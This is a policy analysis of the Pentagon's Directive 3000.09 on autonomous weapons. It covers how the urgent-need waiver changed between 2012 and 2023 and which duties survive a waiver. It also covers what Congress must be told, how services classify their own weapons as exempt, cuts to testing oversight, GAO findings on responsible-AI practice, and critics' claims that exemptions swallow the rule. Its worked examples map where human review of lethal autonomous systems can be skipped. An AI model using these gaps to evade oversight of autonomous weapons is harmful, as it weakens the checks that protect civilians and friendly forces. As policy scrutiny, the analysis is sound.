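| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who may ask | Two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Three under secretaries "or" the Vice Chairman |
| What it lifts | The review rules in an enclosure | The review rules and the policy paragraph that requires approval |
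| Legal review | Expressly kept | Not mentioned |

Three months before Carter signed the 2012 directive, he signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5000.71* (2012), which deals with the urgent operational needs of combatant commanders, the officers who command US forces in a region or for a particular function. The first waiver's similar wording suggests that its drafters were thinking of requests from the field. The removal of "operational" may be only stylistic, but it makes it easier to argue that a gap in the arsenal is enough to justify a waiver.

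The change from "and" to "or" could matter more. The older wording might have meant that each of the three officials could ask for a waiver, or that all three had to ask together. If they had to ask together, any one of the three people whose approval the weapon needed could also have blocked a waiver by refusing to ask for it. Under the new wording, a single reviewer can no longer do that.

The wording of the 2012 waiver gives this stricter reading some support. The 2012 directive stated the approval requirement both in its main policy and in an enclosure that also held the checklist, but the waiver covered only the enclosure. Read literally, the waiver freed the three officials from the checklist but not from making a decision. That may have been a drafting error. The 2023 text removes the doubt by naming paragraph 1.2.c, which contains the approval requirement.

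The 2012 waiver made an explicit exception for "the requirement for a legal review", so lawyers still had to examine the weapon. This exception presumably lasted until 2023, since the amended text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) describes the only published changes, from May 2017, as administrative.

Officials need a waiver only if they want to go ahead without finding that a weapon passed the review. Under the old policy, the three officials could approve a lethal fully autonomous weapon without a waiver by making that finding. Critics have sometimes blurred this difference between a waiver and an ordinary approval. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), a copy of the memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic, said the old policy allowed only non-lethal fully autonomous weapons "unless department officials waive the policy at a high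 level".

### Which duties survive

The Deputy Secretary cannot waive legal review under paragraph 4.2, even though the 2023 waiver text no longer mentions it. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to ensure that lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the services intend to buy or modify, including for consistency with the law of war. A waiver covers only Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, so this duty and others outside those provisions remain.

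| Subject | After a waiver |
|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design must still allow "appropriate levels" of it (1.2.a) |
| Time and area | The weapon must still finish within its commander's limits, break off or get further input (1.2.a) |
| Testing | The service must still test hardware and software in realistic conditions (Section 3) |
| Legal review | Lawyers must still review the weapon (2.9.c) |
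| Operators | The service must still certify their training (2.9.b) |
| AI | The weapon must still follow the department's ethical principles (1.2.f) |
| Fast reprogramming | Testers must still confirm it if the weapon uses AI; otherwise the requirement lapses (Section 3) |
| Risk to non-targets | The separate check lapses, though the law of war still applies (4.1.c) |

However, the legal review may be weaker than under the 2012 waiver, which seems to have kept the Pentagon's general counsel involved. In the ordinary process, lawyers complete both legal reviews in coordination with the general counsel, but that rule is in Section 4, so a waiver removes it. Another paragraph tells the general counsel to coordinate on the legality of weapons "submitted in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c", and that duty arguably lapses too if nobody submits the weapon. Only the lawyers of the service that wants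 the weapon would then be certain to examine it.

Commanders must still use the weapon lawfully and in a way that fits its design, testing and training. Paragraph 2.12.c also forbids them to use weapons outside the four exemptions without "specific approval in accordance with Paragraph 1.2.c", which a weapon with a waiver does not have. Read literally, the paragraph would stop commanders from using a weapon even after the Deputy Secretary had waived its review. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, so the waiver presumably takes the place of the approval.

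A waiver therefore removes an outside check more than it removes standards. The under secretary for research and engineering still evaluates developmental testing, and the Pentagon's operational testing office still judges the weapons under its oversight. But most of the remaining duties fall on the service buying the weapon, and words such as "rigorous" and "realistic" leave it room to decide how much testing is enough when time is short.

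The Pentagon can also fail to meet written duties when there is no emergency. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition software. The finding does not concern waivers, but it is a reason not to assume that a service will meet every remaining duty once the senior review is waived.

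### A commander's request, step by step

Suppose a combatant commander is fighting an enemy that fires missiles from trucks. The trucks hide, launch and leave within minutes, and jamming cuts off American drones from their operators. A company offers a finished drone that can find and attack such trucks by itself. It is an offensive weapon that uses lethal force without supervision, so no exemption fits. Because the company has already developed it, it probably needs only the review before fielding. Without a waiver, the request would go roughly like this:

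1. The commander reports the need through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Army agrees to buy the drone.
2. The Army considers whether the drone needs the senior review. It may ask the working group for advice.
3. Army lawyers review the drone. Testers fly it against trucks, decoys and jammers, and soldiers learn to use it.
4. The Army sends a request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.
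5. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman, verify seven points with the working group's help. One is that the tests have assessed the drone in realistic conditions.
6. If all three approve, the Army sends the drones to the commander. If one refuses, it does not.

A waiver replaces the fourth and fifth steps and leaves the first three the same. After the third step, the commander persuades the Vice Chairman, for example, to ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The Deputy Secretary could grant it the same day, even before the tests finish. The working group has no assigned part in the decision.

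The time a waiver saves depends on how quickly the officials would have finished the senior review, for which the directive sets no deadline. If the legal review, tests and training take 60 days and a slow senior review takes another 30, the waiver would save 30 of the 90 days.

| Route | Days until the drones arrive |
|---|---|
| Senior review starts when the tests end | 90 |
| Officials follow the tests and decide 5 days after they end | 65 |
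| Waiver, with all the tests and training | 60 |
| Waiver, with tests and training cut to 15 days | 15 |

In this example the waiver by itself saves between 5 and 30 days. Cutting the tests and training would save another 45 days, but the waiver does not authorize that. A commander who needs the drones this month will still press for those cuts, and the waiver removes the review by the three officials who would have asked for the test results.

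Now suppose the enemy starts moving its missiles in ordinary delivery trucks, and engineers retrain the drone to recognize them. If the drone had passed the review, somebody would have to ask whether the new targets fell outside the original approval, but a drone with a waiver has no original approval. Paragraph 4.1.b seems to require a senior review when the department modifies a weapon that never had one, unless the waiver is broad enough to cover the change. If the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for "this drone and later versions", the Army could make the change without the reviewers ever considering the danger to real delivery drivers.

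The same is true when the war ends. The Army would still own the drones, and an open-ended waiver would still cover them.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress first required the Pentagon to report waivers in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for a yearly list. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, added a separate notice of each waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The Secretary of Defense must send written notice of "any waiver" under Directive 3000.09, or a successor directive, within 30 days after the waiver is issued. The notice goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. It must include:

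- the rationale for the waiver;
- a description of the weapon or technology that it covers;
- how long the department expects it to last.

The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex. The duty to notify is now law under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025), with no expiry date.

Asking about duration may be useful because the directive does not require the Deputy Secretary to set an end date. The department now has to tell Congress how long it expects a waiver to last, even if the answer is "indefinite".

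The law does not give Congress a veto, and the drones in the example could have been in use for weeks before the committees heard of them. The law covers waivers that the Deputy Secretary grants but not unsuccessful requests. Even an unclassified notice may not be public, because the law requires the Secretary to send it only to the committees. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon also has no duty to report that it has extended a waiver beyond the expected period. They propose requiring an update when this happens, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

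Under section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 (text in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*), the Secretary's yearly report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received waivers, those still under review and those that failed. The lists of approvals and waivers must include dates. The first report was due by December 31, 2025, and was to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considered relevant. Each later report covers only the time since the last one, so a waiver from 2025 could remain in force for years after dropping out of the reports. The requirement ends on December 31, 2029.

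The two laws overlap only partly. The yearly report covers only lethal weapons, while the 30-day notice covers any waiver. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review for an autonomous device that drives people away with a painful but non-lethal beam, Congress should get the notice, but the device would not have to appear in the yearly report.

Section 1061 also amended the yearly report, whose list of waivers must now include weapons that have received a waiver of "any legal review" under the directive. Congress may have noticed that the 2012 protection had disappeared, or may have wanted to cover every possibility. The amendment does not give the Pentagon any new power to skip a legal review, but it requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of legal review granted under the directive for a lethal autonomous weapon.

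A third law, section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024, requires the Secretary to notify the committees of a change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. This law would apply if the Pentagon rewrote paragraph 4.2 to make waivers easier to get, even if nobody had yet received one.

Trump objected to many other parts of the 2026 act when signing it. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) claimed constitutional authority to withhold some of the information that Congress had demanded, including information that could harm national security. The statement does not name section 1061, but it introduces its lists of disputed sections with "including", so they may not be complete. It also objects to provisions that require notice before certain military actions. That objection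 applies less to section 1061, which requires notice afterwards.

### Whether anyone has used it

There is no known public report of an official requesting or granting a waiver under either version of the directive. Basumallik and colleagues discuss the waiver in some detail but give no example of one.

This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon has never used the waiver. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024), officials had been "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the review and with what result. If they do not disclose ordinary approvals, they might not disclose waivers either. No report listing waivers was due before the end of 2025, and the details of any waiver might be in a classified annex.

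If a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the senior review was accurate, nobody had needed a waiver before then. The first yearly report should have shown the committees that were to receive it whether any waivers had been issued for lethal weapons since. The next report is due by the end of December 2026.

### Should urgency be a reason to skip the review?

One argument for the waiver is that the senior review could be too slow for modern war. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as a familiar lesson of Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can adapt. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told Vincent that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ...". The review needs three busy officials to agree, and one may be traveling or a post may be vacant. Soldiers could die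 if this delays a useful weapon.

A formal waiver may also be better than the likely alternatives. A commander who cannot get one might persuade a service to call the truck-hunting drone semi-autonomous by arguing that an operator "selected" all the trucks in a valley. That would misapply the definition, but it would not trigger a notice to Congress. A waiver makes a named official responsible for the decision and, since 2025, creates a record that legislators can question.

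The main argument against the waiver is that the review is most valuable when people are in a hurry. In 2003 the Army took Patriot to war with an identification system that had already performed poorly in exercises. People under pressure tend to accept known defects like this, and the review exists partly to make someone outside the program ask about them. A waiver is most likely when a commander badly wants a new weapon that testers have had little time to examine, which is also when a serious flaw is most likely to go unnoticed.

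If the truck-hunting drone would save two lives a week, waiting 30 days for a review would mean about nine more deaths. Suppose the review might catch a flaw that would otherwise kill 60 people. On a bare count of lives, it is worth the wait only if the chance of catching such a flaw is above roughly 14%. If the review took five days, that threshold would fall to about 2%. Nobody can know the real chance beforehand, and estimating it is much of the reviewers' job. But the example suggests that a faster review would often be a better answer to urgency than no review.

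The case for a waiver is also much weaker before formal development than before fielding. If a weapon will take three years to build, there seems to be little reason why three officials cannot spend a month reviewing the design. Some weapons are developed faster, and Ukrainian workshops have modified drones within weeks, but a program that fast may never have a distinct formal development stage.

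The Deputy Secretary may also not be a neutral judge of urgency. Hicks, who was deputy when the 2023 directive came out, also led Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones quickly. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the program might hasten the Pentagon's choices about lethal autonomous weapons. There is no sign that Hicks used a waiver for Replicator, but a deputy in that position could be asked to decide whether a favorite program should skip a review. The current leadership also sees a broad need for speed. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". An official who took that as a general rule could treat almost any military need as urgent.

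A time limit would address many of these objections with little military disadvantage. The Deputy Secretary could waive the review for 90 days and let the commander use the drones while the three officials reviewed them, using evidence from real operations. If they refused approval, the Army would have to withdraw the drones when the waiver ran out. Paragraph 4.2 already leaves the Deputy Secretary free to do this.

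## Who decides that a weapon is exempt, and what it must still pass

An exemption, unlike a waiver, does not require a decision by the Deputy Secretary or a notice to Congress. The service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt, and a service in a hurry has a reason to favor exemption.

Suppose the Army wants a new gun to protect an overseas base from drones. Its software recognizes hostile drones in radar and camera data and fires on them unless a soldier at a console stops it. The gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets, but it seems to qualify easily for the supervised-defense exemption in paragraph 1.2.d.(2).

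### The Army classifies its own gun

Paragraph 2.9.e of the 2023 directive tells the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies to submit for senior review any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required". They must first decide which weapons require approval, but the directive doesn't name an official in each service to make this decision. For an Army gun, it probably falls to the program office, which manages the gun's design, budget and schedule, with help from Army lawyers.

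The office has to describe how the Army intends to use the gun, and that description can affect whether the gun is exempt. If the stated purpose is to intercept drones attacking the base, the gun is exempt. If the purpose is to keep all enemy drones out of the surrounding airspace, the same gun with the same software might also fire at a lone surveillance drone, which the exemption doesn't clearly cover. A program manager who knows the rules will prefer the first description. That description may be honest, but the directive doesn't require anyone outside the Army to compare it with what soldiers expect to do.

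### A record of the decision

Paragraph 2.2.b makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for ensuring that acquisition guidance includes "a requirement to document the determination" that a weapon is exempt. The program office should record the determination before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition procedure it uses. The second record is useful because the Army may have found new uses for the gun during development. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a new homing missile needs the same records as the gun.

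The paragraph puts the duty on the under secretary, who must issue the guidance, not directly on the program office. If the under secretary never issued it, the Army could arguably classify the gun without writing anything down and still comply with the directive.

It is unclear whether the under secretary has issued the documentation requirement, which belongs in the Pentagon's acquisition policies. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommended changing those policies to give testers an earlier say in programs. By March 2026 the Pentagon had replied that it was updating the policies for every acquisition procedure and planned to finish by January 2028, five years after the directive took effect. The recommendation was not about exemptions, so this is only indirect evidence that the requirement may be missing.

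Even if the guidance exists, paragraph 2.2.b requires very little. It doesn't specify who signs the record or what reasons it must contain, and the program office doesn't have to send anyone a copy, so one sentence in a file might be enough. Congress probably wouldn't see the record either, because the Pentagon's yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons doesn't have to list exempt ones.

### The working group advises when asked

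The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group partly to help with questions of this kind. The under secretary for policy supervises the group, appoints its chair and approves its charter. Besides that under secretary's own staff, its members represent:

- the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment and for research and engineering;
- the Pentagon's general counsel;
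- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the department's work on AI;
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the operational testing office (DOT&E);
- the Joint Staff's directorates for strategy, for communications and cyber, and for force structure, plus the Chairman's legal counsel.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have no seats of their own. That gives the group some distance from the programs it discusses.

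The group is best known for supporting the senior reviewers. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it would "put the paper package together" and that senior officials would still make the decision, although some early press coverage described the group as running the reviews. The group also advises on whether a weapon needs the review at all. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house" for people with such questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

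The group gives this advice only when representatives of a service, Special Operations Command or a defense agency request it. If the Army asked about the gun, the group might tell it to drop the plan to shoot at surveillance drones or submit the gun for review. But the directive gives the group no stated power to call in a weapon that nobody has asked about, or to overrule the Army if it ignores the advice. The group will therefore tend to hear from careful program offices, while an office that has misread the exemption, or doesn't want to know whether its weapon qualifies, can proceed without asking.

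The group's members have other ways to find out. A DOT&E official might come across the gun while looking at test plans. The under secretary for policy has general "policy oversight" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and could presumably ask the Army to explain itself, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could order the Army to submit the gun. All of this depends on somebody noticing a problem, because the directive sets no procedure for checking exemptions. Requiring program offices to send the group a copy of every exemption record would fix that with little extra work.

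Little is known about how the group has worked in practice. When the Pentagon created it, Kallenborn, an outside analyst, told Breaking Defense that it seemed useful but that its value would depend on its members and how the department used it. In the summer of 2023, Horowitz said that "lots of conversations" about different systems were under way, and another senior official told DefenseScoop that the new process had started but that its details were classified. There is no known public count of how often the services have asked for advice or how many weapons they have judged exempt.

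### The policy office and the new drone manager

Requests for review go to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz ran in 2023. In October 2025 the Department of War still listed "Force Development and Emerging Capabilities" among its policy offices. It is unclear whether the smaller office named in the directive still exists within it, or how many people there work on autonomous weapons.

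The policy office now shares this area with a powerful new official. In a June 29, 2026 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Hegseth put one manager in charge of most of the Pentagon's smaller drones, its drone boats and ground robots, swarming software and counter-drone weapons. The memo excludes the largest existing programs. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary and is the "milestone decision authority", the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage.

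The Army's gun is a counter-drone weapon, so the manager would probably decide when it enters formal development, by which point the directive requires an exemption record or the first senior approval. The memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 or change who classifies weapons, so the Army presumably still classifies them. But the memo tells the Army to follow the manager's direction on these programs, and tells every part of the department that "speed of execution is paramount." An Army official who thought the gun needed the senior review would be proposing a delay to the manager, who controls the program.

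Under the memo, the under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must coordinate everything related to unmanned systems with the manager. The memo also creates an executive board, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, to give the manager direction and recommendations. Three of the four officials who vote in the senior reviews have seats on the board. The fourth, the under secretary for policy, receives the requests but has no seat, though the Deputy Secretary may add members.

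The manager may halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows, and could use that power to stop a weapon that somebody had wrongly classified as exempt. That would be an unusual step for an official whose main job is to get drones to troops quickly.

### When a commander wants to use the gun differently

An exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, so the actual use has to match it. Paragraph 2.12.c requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody under their command uses a weapon outside the four exemptions, or modifies it to work outside them, without specific approval under the senior review.

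Suppose the gun has protected the base for a year, and the regional commander now wants to move it to a ridge 15 km away to shoot down drones flying past towards other targets. The gun would no longer be providing local defense of an occupied base. Or suppose a contractor offers software that recognizes the trucks from which the enemy launches its drones, so the gun could attack trucks that are not themselves attacking. Either change would need senior approval, which the commander couldn't obtain alone. The Army would have to send the request, because the directive makes the services and agencies responsible for submitting weapons.

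Without this strict rule, the Army could buy the gun for an exempt purpose and a commander could then use it for any other. But the commander who wants the new use also decides whether it falls outside the exemption, and the directive doesn't require inspections or reports. Honest mistakes are also likely, because the directive doesn't require the exemption record to accompany the weapon. A commander may never have seen the record and may not realize that moving the gun changes its status under Pentagon policy.

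The separation between buyers and users may also shrink. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners intend to discuss "acquisition and service-like authorities" for the command with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress doesn't legislate, they wrote, the Secretary can delegate whatever authorities are available. With such powers, one command might buy a weapon, classify it as exempt and then oversee its own use of it. Special Operations Command already has the duties of both buyer and user under the directive, but the new command would specialize in the weapons that the directive covers.

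### What the gun must still pass

The table lists the main requirements the exempt gun must still meet under the Department of Defense directive, and who outside the Army is supposed to look at the result.

| Requirement | Who does the work | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| A design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Army | General oversight by the under secretary for policy, with no scheduled review |
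| Developmental tests, which find out whether the gun meets its design | The Army | The under secretary for research and engineering evaluates them |
| Operational tests, which find out whether it works for soldiers in realistic conditions | The Army | DOT&E judges the results if the gun is under its oversight |
| Legal review | Army lawyers | The general counsel provides guidance and coordinates on significant legal issues |
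| Consistency with the AI ethical principles | The Army | The CDAO monitors and evaluates the AI |
| Training of operators | The Army certifies it | The under secretary for personnel and readiness sets training policy |

The legal review is probably the hardest of these to avoid. The United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and a separate acquisition directive also requires them, as Wood and Hamilton point out. But the lawyers ask whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, a narrower question than whether it is reliable enough to buy. A gun that occasionally mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone could pass if soldiers had a lawful way to use it, such as switching it off when helicopters were due.

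Reliability is therefore mostly a matter for the testers. Section 3 of the directive requires "rigorous" and "realistic" tests, including a search for unexpected behavior, but sets no number of trials. That number determines how low an error rate the tests can establish. Suppose testers fly friendly aircraft past the gun 100 times and it never targets one. If the trials are independent and represent real conditions, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. A gun with a 3% error rate would still pass all 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At a base with 200 friendly flights a week, that rate would mean six mistakes a week for the soldier at the console to catch. The testers would need about 3,000 flights without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

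Few programs could afford 3,000 flights, so testers would run many of the trials in simulation, which the directive encourages for testing software changes. The results would strictly apply only to the version of the software tested. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. They also note that testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review happens during development. That might reveal a doubtful exemption early, but companies would choose whether to consult the advisers, so the proposal has the same weakness as the working group.

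### The shrinking test office

DOT&E is the most independent of the outside checks because it evaluates weapons but does not buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He argued in the order that some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law.

The remaining staff of 46 can't follow every program. In February 2026, after the cuts, DOT&E was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 active "middle tier" efforts, according to a June 2026 GAO report described in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The middle tier is a faster route that skips some of the traditional acquisition steps, and a program like the Army's gun might well use it. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of such programs.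 The count alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall the cuts caused.

A gun off the oversight list must still go through operational tests, because Section 3 applies whatever a weapon's oversight status, but the Army would be judging its own results. The requirements after fielding are less clear, because the directive calls for data collection and for tests of any new "operating state", such as a new automatic mode, "as directed by the DOT&E." If DOT&E has no one following the gun, it may not give that direction, although the Army would still have a general duty to test changes to the gun.

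In his June 2026 memo, Hegseth told the new portfolio manager to "oversee operational test" of drones and counter-drone weapons and to decide when they are ready for mass production. The memo doesn't mention DOT&E, and it can't have abolished that office's basic duties, which come from statute. But for any of these weapons that DOT&E isn't overseeing, the official in charge of buying it will also be in charge of testing whether it works.

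### Testing policies that are out of date

GAO's December 2025 report, *Weapon Systems Testing*, evaluated the testing rules themselves. GAO compared the policies of the Pentagon and the three military departments with the practices of leading companies, examined documents from selected weapon programs and visited three test organizations. It looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout.

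The Pentagon's rules for buying software and for urgent purchases reflected some of this, but its rules for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely didn't. The departments' own policies generally added little, and the documents of the selected programs had the same gaps. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the departments agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, in which GAO asked the Navy to require continuing user feedback. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and the Army doesn't expect to finish revising its testing policy until the end of 2027.

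GAO was mainly asking how to deliver weapons faster, and it complained that testers arrive too late to help much. Its report isn't evidence that the Army would test its gun carelessly. But a weapon whose software is frequently retrained needs repeated testing. Under the existing rules, the Army may settle the design before testers discover that the gun confuses helicopters with drones. By then, there is pressure to accept the problem and rely on the soldier at the console.

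The report also does not show whether Hegseth's changes made testing worse. A GAO official quoted in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) said that the problems had persisted "through numerous administrations over the past 35 years" and that the investigators had not compared different administrations' policies.

### Ten AI projects

The gun uses AI, so it must also be consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and with the Responsible AI Pathway, a 2022 plan for carrying them out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how the department was putting these into practice. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project.

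| Question about the project | Answers from the 10 components |
|---|---|
| Had they taken at least one step towards governing it? | 10 yes |
| Did any of its requirements match the department's responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Would anybody continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Had they identified risks in using it in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |

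The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that its sample of ten can't show how common these problems are, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some of the projects were also at an early stage. A component that looked for risks and found some may be in better shape than one that found none, so it isn't necessarily bad that six had identified risks. The three that didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because a retrained recognition system can get worse without anybody noticing.

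Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told Eisner that the six tenets come from a memo and are not formal instructions. Under Directive 3000.09, however, the AI in weapons "will be consistent with" both the ethical principles and the Pathway, which organizes its work around those tenets. A program office that ignored the tenets while building the gun would therefore be breaking a binding policy, even if an office building a logistics tool would not.

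The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help program offices comply, had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest. The department's Responsible AI Working Council, which is separate from the autonomous weapons group, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four components said that during that gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. EconoTimes reports that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of work were unfinished in April 2026, so the Army would have to make its gun consistent with a plan that the Pentagon has not finished carrying out. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to charter the council and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by late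 October.

The CDAO has also lost some independence. Until August 2025 it reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also evaluates developmental tests and provides administrative support for the new drone manager. For the Army's gun, two of the outside checks in the table would therefore come from the same part of the Pentagon, which also has a stake in getting new technology into use.

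## Do the exemptions swallow the rule?

The ordinary checks on exempt weapons matter most if nearly every weapon is exempt, and some critics of the 2023 directive suspect this is close to true. Their argument, put together from several sources, is that the exemptions cover most of what the US military wants to build, and that one official can waive the review for the rest. As a result, nobody outside the Pentagon can name a weapon that has gone through the review.

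The argument that the exemptions swallow the rule combines three claims: the exemptions are too wide, the waiver is too easy to get, and the Pentagon reviews almost nothing. Each claim could be true without the others, and the critics don't all make the same ones.

### What the critics claim

In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn, the outside analyst, gave a vivid example of how wide the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles could be. He thought the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". An enemy might attack a robot dog that carries supplies, so the Army could give the dog an autonomous cannon without senior approval. If the dog then came near enemy tanks, it could fight them, even though the exemption allows only equipment as a target and tanks usually have people inside.

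Kallenborn's example omits the condition that an operator must supervise the cannon and be able to stop it. With that condition added, the example fairly shows how broadly the wording could apply. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also has critics, above all Gubrud, who argues that missiles such as LRASM already choose their targets.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's clinic, best known for the complaint about loopholes, direct it mainly at the waiver. Human Rights Watch cites the power to waive the review for urgent military need as its example of "significant loopholes" in the 2023 text, but accepts that an exception for local defense may be legitimate. Scharre, who broadly favors the directive, also calls the waiver "an escape clause from the approval process entirely".

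Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic claims in a short statement that the Pentagon reviews almost nothing. It complains about how little the Pentagon discloses and concludes that nobody seems to have used the review. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead, because they now knew which criteria they had to meet.

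The three claims reinforce each other. A program manager whose weapon doesn't fit an exemption may still get a waiver. If the public sees neither kind of decision, it can't tell whether the rule has ever stopped a weapon.

### From "none" to "no comment"

The public record of reviews is short. In March 2019, more than six years after the original directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had so far "been required to undergo the Senior Review". A Congressional Research Service primer first issued that month, and quoted by Human Rights Watch, likewise said that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, since the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. The primer is weaker support than it seems, because its finding was inferred from the lack of public information and not from a separate check of the Pentagon's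 files.

In 2022, Horowitz, who had just taken over the policy, confirmed at a symposium that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote for CSIS the same year that "no DOD organization has even tried". It therefore seems that no reviews took place for almost the entire time the 2012 directive was in force.

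On January 30, 2023, five days after the new directive took effect, campaign groups at a Pentagon briefing asked whether any weapon had undergone review under the old directive. An official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", though the question didn't require him to name one. Horowitz had answered the same question in public the year before.

DefenseScoop asked repeatedly over the following months and got much the same reply, with no reason given for the silence. But in August 2023 a senior official told its reporter, "We have started that process," and said the rigor of the new text was "being put into practice". This could mean that a weapon had gone to the reviewers, or only that the new working group had started work. In November a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon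 for deployment. By then the Pentagon had announced Replicator, though Hicks said the program's drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

The change from "none" to "no comment", together with the official's remark in August, is weak evidence that something was under review by late 2023. It is weak because a department that expects its first reviews has a good reason to stop answering before they begin, since a sudden refusal later would reveal that one had started.

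Congress has since required more reporting, but the public has learned little. The Pentagon's first annual report on lethal autonomous weapons was due by the end of 2025 and had to be unclassified except for any annex, but no copy is known to have become public. In its March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service dropped its earlier statement that no weapon had gone through the review, but did not report that any weapon had since done so.

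In early 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. The dispute drew attention to the subject but added little to this record. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in such weapons. This does not show whether the department had reviewed weapons that run on other software, as most autonomous weapons probably would.

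### Why nobody used the review for a decade

Breaking Defense wrote that the 2019 statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or that every weapon with those features had received a waiver. Developers may instead have kept their weapons within the exemptions.

Good evidence supports the idea that nobody proposed such a weapon. The first approval is due only when formal development begins. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous programs were still experiments in early 2023, including the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

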